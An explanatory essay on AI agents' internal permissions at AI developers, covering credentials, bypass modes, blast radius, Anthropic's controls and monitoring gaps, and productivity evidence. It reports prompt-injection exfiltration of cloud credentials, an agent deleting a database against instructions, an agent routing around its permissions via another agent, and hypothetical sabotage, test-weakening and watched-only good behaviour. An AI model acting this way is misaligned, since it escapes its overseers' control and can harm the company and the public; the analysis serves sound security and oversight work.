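# Should AI Developers Give Frontier Models Broad Internal Permissions?

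## What does it mean for an AI agent to hold permissions?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a code repository or a messaging system. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can change a file, start a computing job or send a message. The companies that develop the most capable models use agents in their own work, often before the public has access to the underlying model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, and defines it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that develops it. The paper notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release.

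An AI agent working inside an AI company needs permissions to use the company's computer systems. Each permission authorizes the agent to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading a folder, writing to a code repository, or starting a job on a computing cluster.

### One request, from the engineer to the server

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to fix the program that feeds examples into training runs, which crashes whenever it reads an empty file. The agent software sends this request to the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model produces text and cannot open a file or reach a network by itself. Some of that text has the fixed form of a tool call, such as one to read a particular file. The agent software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call. After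 perhaps thirty rounds of reading, editing and testing, the model produces a call to push the corrected code to the company's repository.

The repository is on another machine, and its server has to accept or refuse the push. The agent software therefore attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a computer system and unlocks that identity's permissions. The server then checks which account the credential belongs to (authentication) and whether that account may write to this repository (authorization). If both checks succeed, the server stores the new code. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a narrative review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that the model only proposes an action, and the system around the model determines whether to allow it.

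The server cannot reliably tell from the request why it was made. Surapani and colleagues count up to four parties behind a tool call: the user who set the task, the model that picked the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. The push would look the same to the server if an outsider had copied the token or if the model had made a change that nobody wanted. It would also look the same after a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads (here, say, the bug report) so that the agent serves the attacker. If the credential is a plain API key, the server checks only that the sender has the key, so it cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. Newer tokens carry "scopes", labels for the operations they allow, but a scope such as "email.send" specifies neither the recipient nor the task.

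Security researchers call one version of this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The problem is much older than language models. In a post on agent security, NIST, the US standards institute, traces many of the current difficulties to weaknesses that have troubled identity management for decades. AI agents add a further difficulty because they choose their actions as they go, partly based on text that strangers may have written.

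In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The project's web page still lists it as soliciting comments. Even with a good technical format, the stated intent would normally come from the same model whose intent is in doubt, so a hijacked agent could attach a sensible explanation to a malicious push.

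### Whose account the agent uses

The server's answer depends on the account behind the credential, and a company can supply that account in several ways.

A developer can give the agent a service account, which is an identity for a program with its own permissions. Companies have long used service accounts for ordinary software, and they work well there because a conventional program does the same few things to the same few resources. An agent chooses among its tools while it runs, so an administrator who wants one service account to cover bug fixes, experiments and document searches has to grant every permission that any of those tasks might need. Those permissions stay in place between tasks. They can also grow without anyone deciding that they should. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains tools for email or payments. The advantage of a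 service account is that the logs distinguish the agent's actions from those of staff.

An agent with a delegated identity acts through a person's account and inherits that person's permissions. This is the easy option for the engineer with the bug, since the account already works. But the agent can then reach everything the engineer has gained access to over the years, including repositories and shared folders unrelated to the bug. Token standards such as OAuth can delegate only part of a person's authority, though usually in broad categories. Delegation also makes logs less reliable, because they may attribute actions to the engineer that the engineer never considered. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people for this reason, and they list "on behalf of" arrangements among the unsettled questions. These problems grow when an agent passes work to sub-agents.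 A sub-agent told only to summarize a document doesn't need permission to change it, but may receive that permission along with the credential.

A company can also issue a short-lived token for one task. The agent requests access when it needs it, and an issuing service grants, for example, one hour of write access to one branch of one repository. The agent needs a credential to make that request, so Surapani and colleagues propose a starting identity that proves only which program is running and gives no other access. Deciding what the token should cover is harder. If the task is "fix the bug", a person or program has to specify the files, operations and time limit before the agent has found out where the bug is. There is no widely adopted vocabulary for translating tasks into such permissions.

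These arrangements can be combined, and Surapani and colleagues favour giving an agent a permanent identity for record-keeping and temporary authority for each action. But even the narrowest token leaves the gap described earlier. An agent with one hour of write access to the right branch can use it to fix the bug or to plant a flaw, and the server will accept either change.

### Running an agent with the prompts switched off

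Many agent programs add their own check before a tool call goes out, such as an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow the agent's next action. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes how far a user can relax this check. In manual mode, the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, where interactive sessions now usually start, a second model reviews actions instead of the person. The "bypassPermissions" mode removes the prompts and safety checks, so tool calls run immediately.

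People switch prompts off so they can start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the earlier default prevented this by asking for approval of every file write and shell command.

The name "bypassPermissions" is slightly misleading, because switching off the prompts gives the agent's account no new rights on any server. A push to the repository from an account without write access still fails. The setting removes the pause between the model's proposal and its execution. If the agent runs on the engineer's laptop under the engineer's account, that pause may have been the only safeguard preventing a bad tool call from affecting anything the engineer can access. Claude Code still applies rules that forbid a particular tool, and a command to delete the home directory still triggers a prompt or a refusal, although Anthropic warns that this check can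 miss some commands. Anthropic advises users to run this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access, and adds that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection.

Isolation of that kind is a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, networks and machines a program can reach. OpenAI treats the two controls as separate settings in its coding agent Codex. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically access, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. OpenAI reserves the term "full access" for an agent with neither a sandbox nor prompts. The risk of turning off prompts therefore depends on what the agent can reach. In a sealed container with nothing valuable in it, the worst outcome may be a few hours of wasted work, but on a machine that holds credentials for the training cluster, turning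 off prompts exposes the cluster.

### Capability, affordance and permission

What an agent "can do" may mean its capabilities, its affordances or its permissions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, distinguish the three. A capability is a behaviour that a system can perform under ideal conditions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which the system could act, such as an internet connection. A permission is an authorization to use a capability through an affordance. In their example of a social media site, a system may have the technical access to read posts but no permission to publish them. It may also be permitted to publish but unable to reach the site.

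In the engineer's case, the ability to write a working patch is a capability, the network route to the repository is an affordance, and the account's write access is a permission. A fourth term, propensity, describes what a system tends to do in real use, which can differ a good deal from what it is able to do.

The distinction matters most when an agent has an affordance without a permission. For example, an administrator might leave a password for the training cluster in a configuration file, where the agent finds it while looking for the bug. Nobody has authorized the agent to use the cluster, and a written policy may even forbid it, but the agent can still get in. A weak model might never notice the password or know what to do with it, so a rule without a technical barrier becomes less effective as models become more capable. Stix and colleagues' definition blurs this distinction a little,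 since they describe a permission both as an authorization and as something that developers "enable".

Stix and colleagues also consider deployment context, the combination of the setting and the intended use. A system that transcribes old documents for an army presents a different risk from one that helps it select targets. Deployment context, affordances and permissions make up their DAP framework. They argue for it mostly on the grounds that researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. A company can still list what an agent has access to and remove what the task does not need, a rule known as least privilege.

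They also class AI research and development as a high-stakes context, alongside critical infrastructure and the military, which would make a large part of internal deployment at AI companies high-stakes. Their basis for including AI research is weaker than for the other two, which came from concrete accident scenarios in their literature review. For AI research, they rely on the attention it already gets from companies and researchers, and on the worry that AI systems could speed up their own development. They concede that restrictions make a system less useful, and that a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to lift them or find a way around them.

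### Misuse, loss of control and blast radius

Access can lead to harm with or without a person behind it. Misuse is harm that a person causes by directing or hijacking a model. That person may be an outsider using a planted instruction or a stolen token, or an employee. In their report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues mention a rogue employee who tampers with training so that each new generation of models stays secretly loyal to that employee. Prompt injection is also misuse, even when nobody at the company knows about the attacker.

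Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. An agent that deletes the wrong folder meets only the first condition, because an engineer can halt it and restore the backup. In the DAP framework, such an event is a "deviation" and falls short of loss of control proper. One example is an AI system that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. The framework has two more severe categories: "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction.

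Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of that work, reports that a review of 130 publications yielded only 12 scenarios concrete enough to compare, eight in the bounded class and four in the strict class. Because these are scenarios that people wrote down, the counts reflect what researchers worry about and don't measure how often such events will happen. Sabotage, which falls between a deviation and a catastrophe, is a model's uninstructed use of its access to tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. It can go on for some time before anyone notices.

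An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. The measure doesn't depend on how likely that damage is, so it applies to both misuse and loss of control. If the bug-fixing agent can write only to one branch, and a person reviews that branch before anything else depends on it, the blast radius is small. If the agent instead uses the engineer's own account, the blast radius includes everything the engineer can copy, delete or launch.

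Counting an agent's permissions one at a time will usually understate its blast radius. The rights to read confidential files and to send messages are each fairly ordinary, but together they let an agent send the files outside the company. Some permissions also lead to others. For example, an agent that can manage credentials in a cloud account may be able to raise its own privileges. Any estimate of the blast radius has to include everything the agent could do by combining its permissions or using them to gain more.

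### What is worth protecting

How bad the worst case is depends on what lies within reach. Stix and colleagues separate permission to read a resource, to write to it and to execute something with it, a grouping they admit is imprecise. It is still a help, since theft needs only the right to read and tampering needs the right to write. Inside an AI company the sensitive assets are these:

- Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.
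- Training clusters are the large groups of machines on which companies build models, and access to them allows hidden computing jobs or changes to a training run that leave a backdoor in the finished model.
- Production systems serve the company's customers, so an agent with access to them could interrupt the service, expose private data or alter what users receive.
- Source code includes the company's training methods, which a competitor or a foreign state would like to read, and a flaw written into it can spread to every system that uses the code.
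- Safety research includes the tests that a model must pass before release, and whoever falsifies the results can make a dangerous model look safe.
- Logs and access settings record what each account has done and determine what it may do next, so an agent that can edit them could erase the evidence of an action and then grant itself access to everything else on this list.

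## What can AI agents reach inside the companies that build them?

Anthropic gives Claude, its family of models, enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, calls this level of access "routine" and says staff would have rejected the idea out of hand a year earlier. It also says the access has made the company's developers more productive.

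The statement is hard to interpret because the staff neither name the services nor say how many agents have this access. A service could be an internal dashboard, whose loss would be a brief inconvenience, or the scheduler that assigns jobs to a training cluster. Permission to change a service's configuration is often enough to stop it, so an agent could have this access without anyone intending to give it a dangerous power. The trend is clearer, as Anthropic thinks that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could cause keeps growing as models gain capabilities and access.

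### Agents that write code

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reports that more than half of the code submitted for pull requests (proposed changes that await review before joining the shared code) at Anthropic in July 2026 came from one internal agent system. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says Anthropic can run this system safely mainly because the agents work in temporary virtual machines (simulated computers), which the company separates from its production keys and accounts, and because a person reviews each change before it goes in.

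The virtual machine limits what an agent can do while it is writing code, but merged code runs with the permissions of whatever service includes it. The virtual machine therefore doesn't contain a flaw that gets past the reviewer. Most of the protection against sabotage comes from human review, and the reviewers now receive more code from agents than from their colleagues.

The statements that Anthropic's agents can take down a service and that they work without production keys most likely refer to different agents. Clinton describes one system that writes code, and other agents at the company have other accounts. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that some but not all of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. The most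 commonly used agents had a mixture of protections, including sandboxes that could reach approved websites and some internal tools. Anthropic said these safeguards were changing rapidly, so this description may be out of date.

Anthropic says about 30,000 agents work at once on its main internal platform. It also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on August data, up from under 1% in February. The company uses "leads" for work it rates at a level called AL4, which Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the percentage depends partly on how Claude rated its own work.

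Neither number measures access, since thirty thousand agents in sealed virtual machines could do less damage than one agent with an administrator's account. But nobody can watch that many agents individually, so the limits on each account matter more.

### Whose accounts the agents use

Clinton writes that every agent Anthropic deploys gets its access in one of two ways. Some agents, such as those that sort support tickets or review code, have single-purpose service accounts. Others use an employee's own credentials while the employee is at the keyboard and answers for the result. Clinton warns against arrangements between these two, in which an agent acts under an employee's delegated identity while the employee isn't watching, because it is unclear who is accountable.

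His most detailed example is an agent that helps when something breaks in production. It has three tools:

- It can read production logs, which contain no personal information.
- It can use Slack, the company's messaging system, to open a channel for the incident and run the response there.
- It can draft a document that explains afterwards what went wrong.

The agent cannot edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses. Every action appears in the company's security monitoring system. Before deployment, the worst outcome Clinton's team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines ending up in an already restricted channel.

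In November 2025 the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before the responsible engineer had arrived. It then used Slack to ask a second agent, which could produce code changes, for a fix. The second agent submitted a pull request, which a person reviewed before the fix reached production.

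Clinton regards this as a success for the controls, and on the facts he gives, they did hold. The episode also shows why a list of one agent's permissions is a poor guide to its reach. The incident agent had no right to write code, but it could message an agent that did. This route existed before November 2025, but the older model had never used it. Clinton similarly advises companies to limit access and actions without relying on what they believe a model is unable to do. Anthropic has since made such exchanges between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring the channels.

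Agents can also receive information through Slack that their operators did not mean to send them. After a security exercise, Anthropic staff posted a malicious test prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. When staff posted it, they evidently did not fully know which agents read which channels.

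Claude's access also extends to work on its own successors and safeguards. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff used most at the time. Staff used it for research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, with and without a human operator. Anthropic doesn't say which permissions each use involved, so outsiders can't tell whether "model training" means that Claude writes scripts for a person to run or starts the runs itself.

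At least one employee has given an agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic disclosed the case in August 2026 because the work went wrong. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Until those controls are in place, the protections Clinton describes depend partly on each employee starting an agent in the approved way.

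### What needs a second person

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any request for access to model weights. This rule, one of ten security controls in the February *Risk Report*, also covers "other sensitive resources", which the public version doesn't list. Anthropic redacted part of the rule's description.

Several of the other controls would still apply to someone who had obtained approval or stolen a credential. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, and sensitive resources reject operations from outside approved network locations. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Its weights take up several terabytes, so a low limit makes theft slow and easier to notice. Anthropic doesn't publish the limit, but at ten megabytes a second,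 copying two terabytes would take more than two days.

Most of these checks were designed to stop human attackers, and some would not distinguish an agent from the employee whose account it uses. An agent running on an engineer's approved laptop inside the company network passes the device and location checks, just as the engineer would. The second person's approval is a better barrier, but the approver may see only a request in the engineer's name with a plausible reason attached.

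A different approach is to let people and agents use a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026), which records changes to the company's main safety policy, includes security plans from October 2024 that take this approach. Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights. For example, a researcher could run an experiment through a program that loads the model on a protected machine and returns only the results. The company also wanted to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carries minimal permissions. It described these plans as non-binding.

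By February 2026 Anthropic had the approval rule and the hourly checks, but some people probably still had persistent access to systems that process weights. The *Risk Report* defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to these systems or can request access for a limited time. There would be little reason to include the first group if nobody belonged to it.

Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop such insiders. It designed them to protect against criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, and excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from their scope. Until May 2025 the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

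This exclusion matters for agents because Clinton calls a misaligned agent indistinguishable from an insider. If an agent had standing access to a system that processes weights, it would belong to the group that the controls are not meant to stop. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether any agent has such access. The two-person rule makes it less likely that an agent could copy the weights unnoticed, but it doesn't necessarily keep agents away from every machine where the weights are in use.

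Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security as one of several measures that can block an action before it does harm, alongside sandboxes, pull-request reviews and classifiers (models that screen an agent's actions). A security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the report's ten controls and notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. The two-person rule may be one of the six. The redactions are reasonable because publishing the exact gaps would help a thief, but they mean outsiders can't judge how many exceptions the rule has.

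### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's arrangements don't show how other developers treat their own agents. OpenAI's Codex documentation describes the settings offered to customers, but OpenAI's own researchers may work under different ones. The documentation also doesn't establish which accounts OpenAI's internal agents use or which research systems they can reach. The same questions remain open for Google DeepMind and Meta, and the fact that less is known about their agents' access doesn't mean that access is limited.

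According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits. Anthropic can't see inside its competitors' networks, so its admission about itself is stronger evidence than its claim about them.

### Models that the public cannot test

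The agents inside a company may run on a better model than anyone outside can use. Anthropic says this was not a large concern there in February 2026, because none of its internal-only models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, or had comparable access to company systems.

That had changed by the summer. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model line, and did not plan to release it. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for internal use, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored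 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader capability index, the gap was only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

The size of the lead is therefore uncertain, but it seems to be greatest in the work that internal agents do. Customers and independent researchers cannot test Model 2 as they can the released models. Anthropic's reports cover it, but with a delay. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication. Such gaps are not new or unique to Anthropic, since OpenAI had internal access to GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

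### How far outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these permissions comes from Anthropic, the company that grants them. It has some incentive to present its controls favourably, and Clinton's article appears on a product site that invites readers to contact the sales team. Anthropic has also published embarrassing facts, such as unsandboxed agents and gaps in monitoring, which makes outright concealment less likely, but it still chooses what to measure and what to leave out.

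Outside reviewers have so far worked mostly from what Anthropic gives them. In October, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a review of the August report's misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's review. They could assess whether Anthropic's argument followed from its stated facts, but they could not establish from the report whether an agent's account really lacked a particular permission.

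Even a review of the documents can find serious problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. A company can therefore disclose a good deal and still draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support. METR's conclusion doesn't mean that the risk was high, and the review concerned a different part of the report from the one on access.

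Direct testing gives better evidence about controls. According to the blogger's account of the August report, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company had fixed only some of them by the time it published the report.

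## What is the case for giving a model an employee's access?

Anthropic lets its agents reach important internal systems despite known gaps in its monitoring, arguing that the work is worth the risk. Clinton urges security chiefs to approve more agents, but he also wants each agent to have only the capability its task requires. Anyone arguing for an employee's access therefore has to show that narrower access would leave the work undone, or that refusing broader access would make the company less safe.

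### Work that crosses several systems

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads the photos and files the claim in the company's expense system, which flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit, which may be in a policy document on the shared drive. If Claude can reach only the expense system, it has to stop, but if it can also reach the drive, it can ask whether to read the policy and then carry on.

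Engineering work has the same problem on a larger scale. An agent with access only to the code repository can stop the data-loading program from crashing on empty files. To find out why the files are empty, it may need the storage system, the cluster's logs and a message thread in which another team announced a change, all of which the engineer's account can already access.

But a task that needs four systems doesn't need every system the engineer can open, and in most of the four the agent only has to read. Anthropic's engineers write that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to production. Supporters of broad access can reply that nobody knows at the start which four systems the task will involve. Each stop for permission delays the work, and people check requests less carefully as the number grows. This reply is convincing for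 read access, because the agent has to look around before it knows what to change, though wide read access still exposes the company to theft. The reply is weaker for write access, because by the time the agent needs to write, it can name the file it wants to edit.

### What the productivity studies measured

Anthropic reports very large gains of its own. Its engineers produced around eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard. The company's filing for its stock market listing says that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Both figures measure code output and come from the company that sells Claude. Outside researchers have found smaller gains.

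*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of that rise had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. The company did not assign the tools at random or limit spending on them, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

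The extra output came with less thorough review. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo changes more often, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is poor evidence about sabotage, because developers wouldn't undo a change if they hadn't noticed the flaw in it.

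Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use did not.

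Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, much of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that turns it into a product. If the previous stage delivers *A* times as much and human effort stays fixed, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

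[θ*A*⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. Twice as much code then raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The best empirical argument for broad access is that the gains shrink at the stages agents can't complete. The agents that worked alone could open pull requests but couldn't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues report no effect on releases for them. In their model, a tool that enters the chain later loses less of its benefit in the remaining stages. A company might conclude that agents should also review, merge and release code. Eastwood suggests several remedies in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, including using AI to cut the red tape around approvals.

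A person can also stop a bad change at those later stages, so the permissions that remove the bottleneck also remove that check. Neither study isolates the effect of permissions, because neither team varied what the agents could access. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and Demirer et al. compared adopters with similar developers a year earlier. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can get much of the gain with limited access, since the system behind more than half of Anthropic's pull requests in July worked without production keys.

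### Likelihood times damage

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. They say the likelihood has fallen steadily while the possible damage has grown. Agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so not using them means giving up more than before. The engineers think this strongly favours adoption, as long as the company can make the products safe, and they see the remaining task as limiting the damage.

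The case for broad access has to account for how much damage each failure does as well as how often the model fails. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an older model with narrow access fails in one task out of 10,000, and each failure costs $10,000. A newer model fails a tenth as often, but broad access lets each failure do a hundred times the damage. The expected loss per task therefore rises from $1 to $10.

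| Model and access | Chance of failure per task | Damage per failure | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, narrow access | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| Newer model, broad access | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10.00 |
| Newer model, narrow access | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | $0.10 |

Expected harm rises tenfold even though the model has become ten times more reliable. A company that ran 30,000 tasks a day would go from three failures a day to about two a week. Anyone who only counted incidents would see an improvement and could easily miss that the average loss had risen from $30,000 to $300,000 a day.

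The last row matters most for a decision about access, because the company gets the more reliable model whether or not it widens the model's permissions. The fall in likelihood is therefore no reason by itself to widen them. Broad access adds $9.90 of expected harm to each task, so it has to bring at least that much extra benefit. For many tasks it would, since a few minutes of an engineer's time cost that much, and the argument can justify access to an internal dashboard, for example. It fails for model weights if losing them would do $10 billion of damage, because the expected harm is then $100,000 per task, more than almost any task is worth.

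Anthropic could fairly object that the example assumes every failure does the most damage possible. If only one failure in a hundred used the full reach of the account and the rest still cost $10,000, the average failure would cost about $20,000, and expected harm would fall from the original dollar per task to 20 cents. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that misreads an instruction will rarely happen to choose the most destructive command available. But an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or that is working against its developer, would look for the most valuable target, so the assumption is a bad one in those cases.

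The likelihood of failure also depends on who is trying to cause it. Anthropic reports that prompt injections in one benchmark succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapt to its defences. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. The engineers' post gives no failure rates over time, so their claim of a steady fall is hard to check. The claim also can't hold equally for every kind of failure.

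A company bears the whole cost of leaving an agent unused, but customers or the public may suffer much of the damage from a stolen model or a corrupted product. If outsiders bore nine-tenths of the million-dollar loss, the company's own expected cost would be $1 per task, the same as before it widened access, and it would have no financial reason to notice that the total expected cost had risen.

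### When the company says no

Staff who can't get an approved agent may connect one of their own. Clinton calls this shadow adoption and warns that it leaves the security team with no record of what the agent does and usually no way to turn it off. An engineer with a deadline can give an outside coding tool a personal access token in about a minute, and the tool can then do whatever the token allows. In that case, the company hasn't prevented the access by refusing to approve an agent, and it has lost the logs it would otherwise have had.

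Clinton offers no figures on how often this happens, and his employer sells the approved alternative. An AI developer can also do more than an ordinary company to make this harder, by blocking unknown software on work laptops and limiting where data may go. Providing plenty of approved agents doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic does this, and in August its employees could still start less protected agents by accident.

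He says people go around security because the approved route is slow, which suggests speeding up approval rather than granting broad access. At Anthropic, staff without engineering jobs used Claude Code to build agents for compliance work on an internal platform, where the security team could see them. The agents help with tasks such as answering security questionnaires and flagging changes in vendors' subcontractors. Shadow use is therefore a good reason to approve modest permissions quickly, but not to grant whatever staff would otherwise take, because that reasoning would justify almost any access an impatient employee wanted.

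### Safety research and defence

If a company keeps its own agents out of its systems, attackers using capable models may find its weaknesses first. Clinton expects AI models to uncover vast numbers of old bugs in the coming months and combine them into working attacks. He reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have already found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. An agent can't search a company's code for flaws without permission to read it, and it needs access to production logs to respond to incidents.

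Alignment research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions, can require even deeper access. An agent doing this research might train small models with deliberate flaws, examine the internal workings of a large one and read transcripts of other agents at work. Business Standard describes a concern that AI will speed up the development of new models and leave researchers less time to evaluate them. Automating safety research is one possible response, since this research is likely to fall further behind if a company lets agents build stronger models but keeps them out of safety work.

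But people would use this research to decide whether such agents deserve trust. An agent trying to help its successors pass a safety test could weaken the test or misreport the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI autonomy may need limits in areas including alignment research, according to Business Standard.

Developers can meet much of this need by giving an agent deep access to a few things. Anthropic's incident-response agent was useful without the right to edit code. A research agent could likewise experiment on a copy of a model in a sealed environment, with no access to the tests that decide whether a model is released. This works less well for research than for incident response, because some experiments have to alter the weights themselves, and a company may not know which results to doubt until someone has repeated the work.

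### Widening access in steps

A company that never extends an agent's permissions won't learn how the agent would use them. Clinton proposes turning an agent on for a small group, monitoring the records of what it does, and then expanding access. He calls this an "admin-paced rollout" and says it is Anthropic's default.

The bug-fixing agent might start by reading one repository and proposing patches. If that goes well, the company could let it merge changes to a minor internal tool, and later start small jobs on the cluster. A bad habit that appears at the merging stage damages the minor tool. If the company had given the agent the engineer's whole account on the first day, the same habit might first have appeared in a training run.

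A company can estimate how much evidence each step needs. When an agent completes *n* similar tasks without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A team that has watched an agent complete 200 tasks without a failure can conclude only that it probably fails less than 1.5% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company needs roughly 300,000 tasks without a failure. At 30,000 tasks a day that takes ten days, which is feasible for a large developer.

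The calculation assumes that the tasks are alike, that someone would notice a failure and that the agent stays the same. The last assumption often fails, because a new model can use old permissions in new ways, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did after an upgrade. A careful company would have to repeat at least part of the trial with each new model, but commercial pressure discourages this. The first assumption fails whenever access widens, because a clean record of reading files is little evidence of how an agent will behave once it can delete them. A model that behaves well because it expects to be watched would also pass every step.

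These problems weaken the evidence that each step provides, but granting everything at once would provide no evidence beforehand. The problems are instead a reason to take small steps and be willing to reverse them early, because permissions are hard to withdraw once daily work depends on them.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives argued publicly in late 2026 about how far the steps should go, although they mostly discussed society at large. In November, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) then made the disagreement public. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei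 Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, the disputed view was that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems, a view Axios's sources described as common inside Anthropic.

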